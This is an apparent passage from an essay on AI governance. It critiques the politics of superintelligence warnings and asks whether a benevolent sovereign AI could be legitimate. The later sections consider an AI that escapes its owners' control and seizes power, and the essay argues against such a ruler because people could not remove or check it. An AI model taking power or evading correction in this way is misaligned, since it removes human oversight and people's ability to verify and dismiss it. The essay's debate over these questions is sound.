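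This describes Musk or Altman better than it describes the writers who developed the idea of machine rule. The Technocrats thought engineers deserved to govern. Yudkowsky, however, said that programmers deserved no bigger vote than anyone else, and MIRI now asks elected governments to stop the engineers. Also, if an AI escaped its owners' control, company leaders would no longer hold the power.

Calling a proposal technocratic doesn't solve the problem it addresses. If countries race to build dangerous AI because none of them can safely stop alone, that race is real no matter who first described it. But solving the problem needn't mean leaving the decisions to experts or machines. When governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, scientists explained the danger, and politicians negotiated the timetable and gave poorer countries extra time.

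Keeping AI out of government could also do harm. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that with AGI, the state in a free society might become despotic because it can watch and control everyone, or lose its legitimacy because private groups become much more capable than the state. If a company's AI settled disputes in an hour and the courts took three years, many people would stop going to court.

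### Who gains from the warnings

O'Sullivan's main complaint is about power in the present, and he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it, and that their warnings make them seem indispensable, which helps them raise money and keep control of decisions. Meanwhile, he argues, the public debates an imaginary ruler and neglects the software that already governs people, such as the systems that time Amazon warehouse workers' movements.

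The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), similarly sees human extinction by AI as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. He was responding to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

Self-interest explains some of these warnings much better than others. Altman may gain when investors believe that he is building humanity's last invention. Coxon gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. MIRI wants to end the race altogether, a position unlikely to attract investors. Most industries that sell dangerous products have also preferred to deny the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades.

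O'Sullivan's evidence that governments neglect present harms is mixed as well. He cites an American executive order that placed its strictest duties on the makers of very large models, but President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. Present and future dangers can also call for the same remedies. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to show their systems are safe before releasing them and that international agreements should limit the most dangerous research, and MIRI would agree with much of that.

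He is more persuasive about the word "inevitable". When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." Dean Ball of OpenAI, who otherwise has little in common with him, made a related complaint about the "silent consensus". Anyone who accepts that superintelligence is coming regardless has stopped asking whether people should build it.

### A ruler nobody chose

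Suppose an AI took power without permission, then governed so well that poverty and war ended and most people were glad. Competence is a weak justification for ruling, but results that people have enjoyed might seem a better one.

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tested a similar idea with a story about neighbours who set up a public entertainment system, in which each of them spends one day a year playing records and telling stories over loudspeakers. You have often opened your window to listen, and now they tell you it is your turn. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, because other people cannot create an obligation just by giving you something you never asked for. A. John Simmons distinguishes between a state that is justified, because it does more good than harm, and one that is legitimate, because it has a right to command the people it rules. By that standard, the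 AI could do more good than harm and still have no right to command anyone.

If legitimacy requires actual consent, though, hardly any government is legitimate. Most people are born into a state and never agree to its rule. David Hume (1748) compared the claim that they consent by staying to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Nobody could leave the Sysop, so the people under it could not be said to consent even in this weak sense.

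One difference between a state and a sovereign AI is that citizens can vote out the people who run their state, even if they never agreed to the state itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could stop being kind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. People under a benevolent AI they could not remove would be in the same position, however pleasant their lives were. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a law of physics. That would answer the objection if the AI's motives were that reliable, but people would have to be sure of them before giving up the means to correct a mistake.

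Justifying a ruler by its results also requires somebody to know what the results are. In Mao's China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, and the central government took grain based on those figures. More than 30 million people starved. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and politicians want to win the next election. A superintelligence could probably measure harvests far more accurately than Mao's officials did, but if it also ran the statistics office and the newspapers, people would have no independent way to check how well it governed. To prove that it governed well, it would have to let them collect their own figures and dismiss it if the figures were bad, which would mean giving up the final say.
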